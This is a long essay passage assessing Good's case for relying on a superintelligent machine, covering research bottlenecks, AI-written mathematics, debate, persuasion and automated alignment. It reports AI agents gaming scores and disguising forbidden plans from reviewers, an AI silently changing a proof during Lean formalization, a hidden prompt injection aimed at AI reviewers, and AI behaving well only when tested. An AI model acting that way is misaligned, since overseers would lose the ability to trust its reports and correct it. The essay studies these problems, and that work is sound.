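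Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took far less time to design than to make and test. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and its American government partners settled the vaccine's design two days later. A superior mind that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved those two days. The United States authorized the vaccine on December 18. Researchers were thinking throughout those eleven months, but they spent most of the time making and testing doses. In the main trial, about 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease in ordinary life.

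The economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) extends the calculation to a research budget. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labor. If AI could do everything covered by that third, and do it infinitely well, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.5 times. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which makes them 1.5 times as fast too. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as telescopes. If AI can do only half of what the third pays for, the speedup is at most 1.44 times. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do everything the third pays for and roughly half the tasks that human researchers now do.

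These figures are based on the assumption that slow tasks hold up a project about as much as they do in Amdahl's law. Jones draws this assumption partly from an earlier study of hundreds of fields, which he co-wrote, but that study measured the effect of changing the people on a team, not the machines. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. His model may even overstate the speedup in some cases, because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on more technicians, but spending more doesn't make cells divide faster.

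### Needing fewer experiments

Amdahl's law treats everything except the thinking as fixed, but a better mind might redesign the project to need less of everything else. Suppose the seven slow years in the first case consist of seven one-year experiments, each chosen based on the result of the last. If the machine chose so well that two experiments were enough, the project would take just over two years, or about 4.9 times as fast, whereas faster thinking about the original plan could never bring it below seven years.

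Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so a machine that designed much better drugs would also shorten the trials. A trial needs more patients when the drug's effect is small compared with the ordinary variation between patients, and halving the effect quadruples the number needed. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 400 patients in each group to detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 25 to detect one of 0.8.

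The search for rare side effects would be harder to shorten. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a harm that affects one patient in a thousand, they need about 3,000 patients, however effective the drug is. A machine that understood the body well enough to predict such harms could reduce the need to test so many patients, but only if people trusted its predictions.

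People can also do some of the slow work before an emergency. Manufacturers update flu vaccines every year without a new large trial of whether they prevent disease, because only the strains change. If a machine helped people develop and test similarly adaptable vaccines against other viruses before an outbreak, it could save months that greater intelligence could not save once the outbreak had begun. Researchers have already made some progress on such vaccines, so a superior mind might add less than it first seems.

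The redesign argument is probably the best defense of the fourth premise, but nobody knows how many experiments a superior mind could skip. A mind can skip an experiment only if it has good reason to expect a particular result. Engineers can often skip experiments because they have reliable theories of how structures behave, while biologists usually lack theories that reliable.

### Mathematics, biology and software

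Jones expects superintelligence to speed up fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, much more than drug development or particle physics. The results so far partly fit this prediction.

AI has progressed extremely fast in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with definite answers. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5 percent. Epoch later corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new set in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

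The mathematicians who wrote those problems already knew the answers, but the fourth premise is about problems that nobody has solved. Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved two of them in a fixed-budget run in September 2026. That 3 percent is far below 97.6 percent, but human mathematicians had not solved any of the 68, so those two solutions may be better evidence for the premise than the whole of Tier 4. A larger budget might produce more. OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October suggests so, if enough of them are correct.

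In biology, AI's contribution is harder to determine. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a Copenhagen group's claim that it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Claude relied on those findings, it may still have contributed something useful, but people had already done much of the slow work.

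The drug rentosertib is a clearer case. Insilico Medicine designed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico used AI to choose a protein to block and then design a molecule to block it. The company says it went from choosing the protein to a drug candidate in about 18 months, a stage that usually takes four years or more.

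*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with side effects was similar in every group. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters among the 18 who took the highest dose once a day, and fell by an average of 20 milliliters among the 17 on the placebo. This result is promising, but it doesn't show that the drug works, because the groups were small and their ranges of uncertainty overlap.

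Insilico began looking for the drug around 2019 and took about six years to reach this point. The two main trials of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, treated 1,066 patients for a year, and regulators will probably want similar trials for this one. AI seems to have saved a few years at the start, but the later stages depend on recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to their lungs.

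Programmers, like mathematicians, don't have to wait for cells or patients, yet the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36 percent of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree.

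That 36 percent is only a rough illustration. Programmers may have put the extra code into larger releases, or AI may have led them to write more code than they needed. AI could also take over the testing and planning. But the study suggests that software development has bottlenecks of its own, and that producing more software doesn't necessarily give people more of the software they want.

### Does ability in one field carry over?

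AI's success in mathematics would be stronger evidence for the fourth premise if a system that could solve hard mathematical problems could probably also prevent pandemics. In people, different intellectual abilities tend to go together, at least to some extent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we shouldn't expect the same of AI.

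Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the ability to do so for many goals in many environments. A mind can be good at some goals and bad at others, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to combine its strengths and weaknesses into a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI intelligence "strange" because AI systems work differently from people and have a different history, so their strengths and weaknesses are less familiar to us. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. A high IQ score therefore shows much less about an AI system than it might about a person.

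A strange mistake doesn't show that an AI system is useless at other things. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program misidentifies it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see, although some critics conclude from such errors that the programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

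Kelly further claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. This doesn't follow, because we could call a machine superintelligent without giving it an overall score if it were better than the best people at biology, engineering, diplomacy and nearly everything else. The better objection is that researchers have to test each of these abilities separately. Even a machine that was superhuman at all of them might face more obstacles in some fields than in others.

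Amodei is confident that AI will speed up progress in biology, but less confident about economic development, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will make peace more likely, because both sides in a conflict can use it.

### Betting on AI to stop climate change

Some people already want to act as though the fourth premise were true. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was asked about the energy AI needs. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it was not organized to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem.

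According to *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency, data centers, which run AI along with most other online services, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. The agency expected this to rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. It estimated that generating electricity for data centers produced about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that this would rise to about 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew especially fast.

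The IEA also estimated that existing uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if widely adopted, but it warned that nothing yet ensures this adoption. The cut would be well above the emissions from data centers, but less than a quarter of the 6-billion-tonne gap that the UN expects that year between emissions under governments' full pledges and a path that keeps warming below 2°C.

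The IEA's estimate leaves out breakthroughs, which Schmidt is betting on. Besides saving energy, a breakthrough could make technology cheap enough to remove the need for coordination. In the example of a hundred equal countries, each gained only $50 million from a cut that cost it $1 billion. If AI lowered that cost by more than 95 percent, to below $50 million, every country would have a reason to make the cut without a treaty. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, so a 95 percent fall isn't absurd. Amodei hopes AI will make it so much cheaper to limit climate change that many objections no longer apply.

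Even a very cheap solution would leave some political problems. Governments would still have to decide where to build power lines, whether to close coal plants before they wear out, and what to do for their workers. Removing carbon dioxide from the air is harder still, because whoever pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. At $100 a tonne, removing the 320 billion tonnes needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C would cost $32 trillion. If AI reduced the price to $10, the bill would still be $3.2 trillion, and countries would have to agree on how to divide it.

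The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha, in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026), argues against taking this kind of risk. She first distinguishes two machines that people might have in mind. One would have every intellectual ability to the greatest possible degree. Nobody knows how to build it, and she thinks it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. The other would be better than people only at the things that matter for human problems. People are more likely to manage to build this one, but they don't know which abilities it would need and might leave out ones that a solution requires.

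Her second argument is that climate change and poverty are partly coordination problems. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and be affordable and quick enough to carry out. There may be no such solution, and if there is one, it may be extremely hard to find. She concludes that superintelligence is much more likely to fail to solve these problems than to succeed, and that making climate change worse to build it is an unacceptable risk.

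The second argument is stronger. A machine could lack some possible abilities without lacking anything essential, and people often build useful tools without knowing in advance everything they will need. De Villiers-Botha's doubts about whether current methods can produce such a machine also rely on research from 2024 or earlier, before the recent progress in mathematics. Requiring a solution to be acceptable to everyone may be too strict, since the Montreal Protocol succeeded without satisfying everyone. But she is right that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a solution when people's interests conflict. The lack of good evidence that superintelligence would succeed is a reason not to rely on it, but doesn't show that failure is much more likely.

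She may also overstate how much building the machine would add to emissions. Even the IEA's high estimate for data centers, 500 million tonnes a year, is less than 1 percent of the world's present emissions. She may understate the danger of relying on the machine, since governments would do far more damage if they gave up on their climate targets because they expected AI to save them. They can allow companies to build data centers, require them to use clean electricity, and keep cutting emissions elsewhere. Those cuts will reduce warming even if AI never produces a breakthrough, and they will leave less carbon dioxide to remove if it does.

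## Checking answers that people cannot follow

Good's fifth premise, that people could tell a superior machine's good solutions from its bad ones, is hard to reconcile with his first two. If the problems of survival exceed human understanding, people may be unable to recognize a correct solution when the machine produces one. People who could recognize one would understand the problems better than the argument claims. A defender of Good therefore seems to have to give up either the claim that people need the machine or the claim that they could use it safely.

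Finding an answer and checking one are often different jobs, although the dilemma depends on treating understanding as a single ability. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, and the first 22 primes fail before 83 works. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues split a 250-digit number into two primes of 125 digits each, which took as much computing as one processor core would do in about 2,700 years. A person could check their answer by hand with 15,625 single-digit multiplications and a lot of addition.

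So people can sometimes check a solution that they could not have found in any reasonable time. Even cognitive closure need not prevent checking. Edward Jenner had no concept of a virus in 1796, but he infected a boy with cowpox, later exposed him to smallpox, and saw that he stayed well.

Some answers are as hard to check as to find. If a machine gives a traveling salesman a route through 25 cities, he can add up 25 distances to see how long it is. Checking that no shorter route exists is much harder, because mathematicians know of no quick method that works for every set of cities. People might similarly be able to check that a machine's plan would work but not that there is no safer one, and a government considering a dangerous plan would want to know both.

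### How people could check solutions to survival problems

Formal proof is the most secure check. A computer can confirm that each step follows from stated assumptions, and engineers already use such proofs to show that some programs never do specific things. But the assumptions have to describe the world correctly, and no proof could show that a vaccine is safe or that a treaty will hold.

People can check many other answers by experiment. NASA measured how far its spacecraft had shifted an asteroid's orbit, and it could repeat the test on another asteroid. Anyone who builds a machine to remove carbon dioxide from the air can measure how much it removes. People can run such tests without following the reasoning behind the design, as long as the test resembles the real use and they can survive a failure.

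Neither method works well for outcomes that people see only once, and too late to correct. Suppose a machine recommended a new arrangement of nuclear forces and said it would reduce the chance of nuclear war to 0.1 percent a year. By the 3/*n* rule for rare side effects, people would need about 3,000 years without a war to be 95 percent confident that the risk was no higher than that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war since then are only enough to rule out, with the same confidence, a constant risk above about 4 percent a year. At 4 percent a year, a war within 18 years would be more likely than not.

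Experiments can test only parts of the solution to most survival problems. Laboratories can test each vaccine and air filter against an engineered pandemic, but only a real attack would show whether the defenses work together against someone who has studied them. Experiments can test almost all of asteroid deflection but little of what would prevent nuclear war. This is a problem for Good's argument, because people can check a machine's answers most easily on problems like asteroid deflection, where they have already made good progress without one.

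### A proof nobody can survey

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to check a superior mind's answers, and mathematicians have been arguing about a version of the problem for fifty years. By the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced a proof that depended on a computer.

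Appel and Haken's argument starts by supposing that some map needs five colors, in which case there must be a smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that four colors are enough for any map containing it if they are enough for all smaller maps. Four colors are enough for every map smaller than the smallest one that needs five, so they would be enough for that map too. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colors. The computer took about 1,200 hours, and no person could check its work step by step.

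The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could survey the computer proof of the four-color theorem, so he argued that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who had a genius called Simon among them. Simon at first proves his results in the usual way, but later he only assures his colleagues that they are true, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer had the same logical form, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable than the Martians had about Simon.

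A superintelligence could easily become Simon, but mathematicians have since found a way to check proofs that requires less trust in the computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished rewriting the whole proof of the four-colour theorem for a *proof assistant*, a program with a small core that checks every step against fixed logical rules. Mathematicians no longer have to trust the long special-purpose programs that Appel and Haken used, though they still have to trust the core, the hardware and the definitions.

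The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is only a way of finding out whether something is a proof, so another reliable way would do as well. This seems right for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. But understanding a proof also helps people notice when the theorem doesn't answer the question they meant to ask.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it grouped the published results into 372 families, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that only about 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, software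 that checks proofs.

OpenAI called the 722 manuscripts it released raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. It had helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs for an earlier and much smaller release, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and had taken responsibility for their correctness.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the errors, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding those behind the withdrawals.

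Outside mathematicians are working through the rest slowly. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

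Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". That reply proves little, since somebody would have to check it too. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that amateurs have used the mathematician Youness Lamzouri's method to get AI models to produce results that the amateurs do not understand.

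If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can be very confident that the formal statement follows from the axioms. They still have to check that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Even if it does, the written argument may be wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Their theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, because the product equals −1 when *x* is 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the original argument was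 sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One bound claimed in the paper depends on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to believe the theorem, but they do not yet know whether the paper correctly explains why it is true.

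Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that the model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. So even for a very hard problem, checking the answer was quicker than finding it, at least when machines did much of the checking. Human review is much slower. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

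These results support the fifth premise for problems that people can state exactly. Unlike AI benchmarks, which come with known answers, a Lean proof lets people check an answer that nobody knew before. With a survival problem, the statement itself may be flawed. A machine could prove that the software running a power grid always meets its safety specification, even though the specification omits a way the grid could fail. People would have to notice the omission themselves, because the proof would not reveal it.

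### Judging a debate

When people cannot check an answer with a formal proof or a timely experiment, they have to judge the arguments for it. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each system tries to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the point on which they finally disagree. If one system says that a 300-page safety analysis is sound, the other can point to a single wrong figure on page 212. The method relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

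Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, only one of which was correct. The judge had to choose between the answers without reading the story, and saw only the debate, in which software marked the quotations that really came from the text. Human judges picked the correct answer 88 percent of the time, up from 60 percent without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges got 76 percent right, up from 48 percent.

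The judges in that experiment lacked a text that the debaters could quote to them. A person judging a superintelligence might have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues came closer to that situation in another 2024 study by using weaker AI models as judges and including mathematics and programming questions. Debate worked better than advice from one AI that argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when there was no hidden text, the judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone.

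In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. People were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to a single AI adviser, although the gain was smaller for people who began with skeptical views. The researchers could measure accuracy because experts had already settled the answers, so they could not run the same test on questions that no expert can answer.

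A dishonest debater could also build an argument with thousands of steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win without doing vastly more computing than its opponent. Their proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the probabilities of individual steps. Many practical arguments may meet this condition, but a judge would need a way to tell which ones do.

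Replacing the human judge with an AI would save time but give a dishonest debater other ways to win. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a scientific paper, since retracted by its publisher, contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers to review it favorably. The text was tiny and matched the color of the graph around it, so a human reader would probably have missed it.

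### Persuasion and approval

The simplest test would be for the machine to explain its plan and for people to approve it if the explanation convinced them, but a machine might be convincing even when it was wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. One experiment included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more money when they persuaded people. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further.

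In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accuracy apparently mattered little, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

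People's approval of a plan is evidence in its favor only if they are more likely to approve a sound plan than an unsound one. Suppose half of a machine's plans are sound, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound ones and 30 percent of the unsound ones. An approved plan then has a 75 percent chance of being sound. If the machine argues so well that reviewers approve 90 percent of both kinds, the chance falls to 50 percent, the same as before the review. The reviewers might not notice the change, since they would feel just as convinced as ever. And if developers train the machine to win approval, they will reward it for any persuasive errors that get through.

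The study does not show that an AI could mislead a committee of experts who had months to check its claims. The participants were strangers discussing British policy for about 14 minutes, with nobody else there to rebut the AI. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A government could reduce the risk of being misled by limiting how much the AI says, checking its facts independently and waiting before deciding.

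A well-informed opponent might help even more. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the AI debaters were made more persuasive, presumably because the debater with the correct answer had better evidence. So a persuasive machine is most dangerous when it argues alone, or when its opponent cannot find the error either.

### Asking the machine how to control it

Alignment is probably the hardest case. Good's 1965 proviso was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but its advice would be worth following only if it was already trustworthy. A machine that wanted to escape control would also offer such advice, and would have good reason to make it sound sensible. People would therefore need independent evidence of the machine's honesty.

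People do not have to trust an adviser whose answers they can check, so relying on a machine for advice about control is not entirely circular. If a notorious liar gives someone the factors of 8,051, one multiplication will show whether they are right. If the machine's advice about control consisted of theorems and quick, safe experiments, its motives would matter much less. But the most important question is how the machine will behave when it is powerful enough to resist correction, and testing that directly would mean giving it that power.

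A common reply is to proceed in steps. People would first build an AI system about as capable as a human researcher, whose work they could check by ordinary means. They would use it to align a slightly more capable system, which would then help align the next. Nobody would have to take advice from a superintelligence before a long series of weaker systems had helped make it safe.

OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023. It formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years, using a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to develop ways of training AI on tasks that people could not easily judge, and to search the resulting system for hidden problems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Both leaders left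 in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so the plan never had a full trial.

Errors could also build up from one step to the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues used four games to estimate how often a chain of AI overseers would succeed in controlling a stronger system. They measured strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points out of eleven. They estimated that oversight across a gap of that size would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate, but only about 10 percent in a game about finding planted flaws in computer code. The games are rough stand-ins for real oversight, so the exact figures matter less than the large difference between tasks.

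The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful defense of the stepwise approach in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He says it could fail because an AI deliberately sabotages the research, or because people can't tell good research from bad even when the AI is doing its best. He also distinguishes empirical research, which people can check by running experiments, from conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future system would behave in a situation that nobody can safely create. Alignment researchers already disagree deeply about each other's conceptual work, so they may be poor judges of an AI's.

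Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical work first and using the results to make the conceptual work easier to trust. For example, AI systems might develop better methods of detecting deception, and people could test these on models they had deliberately trained to deceive. He thinks the approach has a real chance of success, although people may not have enough time for it. The approach would need AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, which is well short of the machine Good had in mind.

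### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the empirical part in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten kinds of bad behavior in smaller AI models, including *deception* (stating something the model privately knows to be false) and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

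For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the smaller model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model on three to five safety tests and measured how much the method had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The agents shared their results and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one safety test from the agents, and for all ten behaviors the top-scoring method improved the model's result on that test.

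The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the behaviors. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did just as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human idea.

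Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest. The human participants submitted an idea once, while the agents could learn from their failures and try again. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The researchers suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the same ten behaviors, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence for the stepwise plan, because a weaker system made a stronger one behave better. But the difference in ability was small, and the early version had already received some training related to alignment.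 Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, so independent replication would be useful.

The researchers found that the agents had also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In some cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the cheating affected the main results. But they used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to confirm suspected cheating, so the checker might share some of the agents' blind spots. They say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might escape it.

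Critics reply that failures people can measure are the easy part of alignment. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and others, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which argues that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's judgment is flawed and they would miss the researchers' errors. Chen's team accepts that its results may not extend to such tasks. It chose behaviors that already had good tests, so it could tell from a score whether a method worked. The agents would have no score to improve for a behavior that nobody had thought to test.

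A score can also mislead when the system being tested can recognize the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while the tests were running. Researchers had discovered the higher emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. An AI system might similarly behave well whenever it suspected a test, but if it misbehaved only when it could overpower its overseers, they could not safely run the equivalent of a road test.

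Chen and colleagues propose training another AI to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of models. Developers could test it on past generations by giving it only what people knew at the time and comparing its predictions with what happened. This might work for failures that develop gradually, but it would be much less reliable for a failure that first appears when a system can overpower people, since no earlier generation would have shown it.

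## How much to hand over

Even if a superior machine finds good solutions and people can tell that they are good, people still have to decide how much power to give it. Good's sixth premise is that they could rely on the machine without losing what they meant to preserve. Whether this is true depends on the kind of reliance. A laboratory that uses a machine to design a vaccine risks much less than a country that lets one run its government.

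### Five degrees of reliance

If a deadly new virus were spreading from a large city and people had a machine much better at epidemiology than any human expert, they could treat the machine as a tool, an adviser, a delegate, a ruler or a successor.

A *tool* does only the tasks people set it. Scientists ask it to design a vaccine or estimate how fast the virus is spreading, and officials decide what to do with the answer. People make every decision, including what to ask. They have to trust particular answers, but they can test many of them, and they can stop using the machine whenever they like.

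An *adviser* recommends a whole plan, such as closing the airports for three weeks and vaccinating bus drivers before pensioners. The government can refuse the plan, but if it accepts, it is trusting the machine's priorities as well as its facts, because the plan that saves the most lives may not save the most years of life. The government can easily go back to planning for itself if it still employs people who know how.

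A *delegate* acts by itself within limits. The health ministry might let the machine distribute vaccine and move patients between hospitals, but not exceed a budget or confine anyone at home. People keep the power to set the limits, overrule the machine and take back the job, but they can't recover doses it has already handed out. They have to trust that it will respect the limits and that they will notice in time if it doesn't.

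A *ruler* decides who must stay at home and has the police enforce the order, and nobody can overrule the machine. People may keep their lives, their health and a good deal of comfort, but they have to trust the machine's aims for as long as it rules, because they can't correct them. They can take back power only if the machine lets them.

A *successor* takes humanity's place. The virus kills everyone, and machines carry on with science, art or whatever else they do. Some of what people valued might last. Anyone who welcomes this outcome has to trust that the machines' existence would be worth having, and nobody would be left to change course if it weren't.

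A tool is enough if people only lack a vaccine. But climate change and the threat of nuclear war persist mainly because governments fail to coordinate, and governments that ignore human advisers could also ignore a machine's advice. A machine with the power to rule could force them to act. The temptation to give a machine that power is therefore strongest for the problems that human politics handles worst.

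### From knowledge to authority

The case for making the machine our ruler seems simple. Some political decisions are better than others, the machine knows best which ones are better, and we would get better decisions if it made them, so it should have authority over us. Philosophers have long argued about the human version, rule by the people who know most, which they now call *epistocracy*.

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) rejects the last step of this argument. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. But he defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and he thinks knowledge alone doesn't give anyone that power. He calls the mistake the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which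 operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Most people never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another test. He proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. This excludes objections from people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their own race should rule the others, but someone can be mistaken and still be qualified. Suppose one religion is true. Its believers then know something important about how to live, but that alone doesn't entitle them to rule people who reasonably doubt it.

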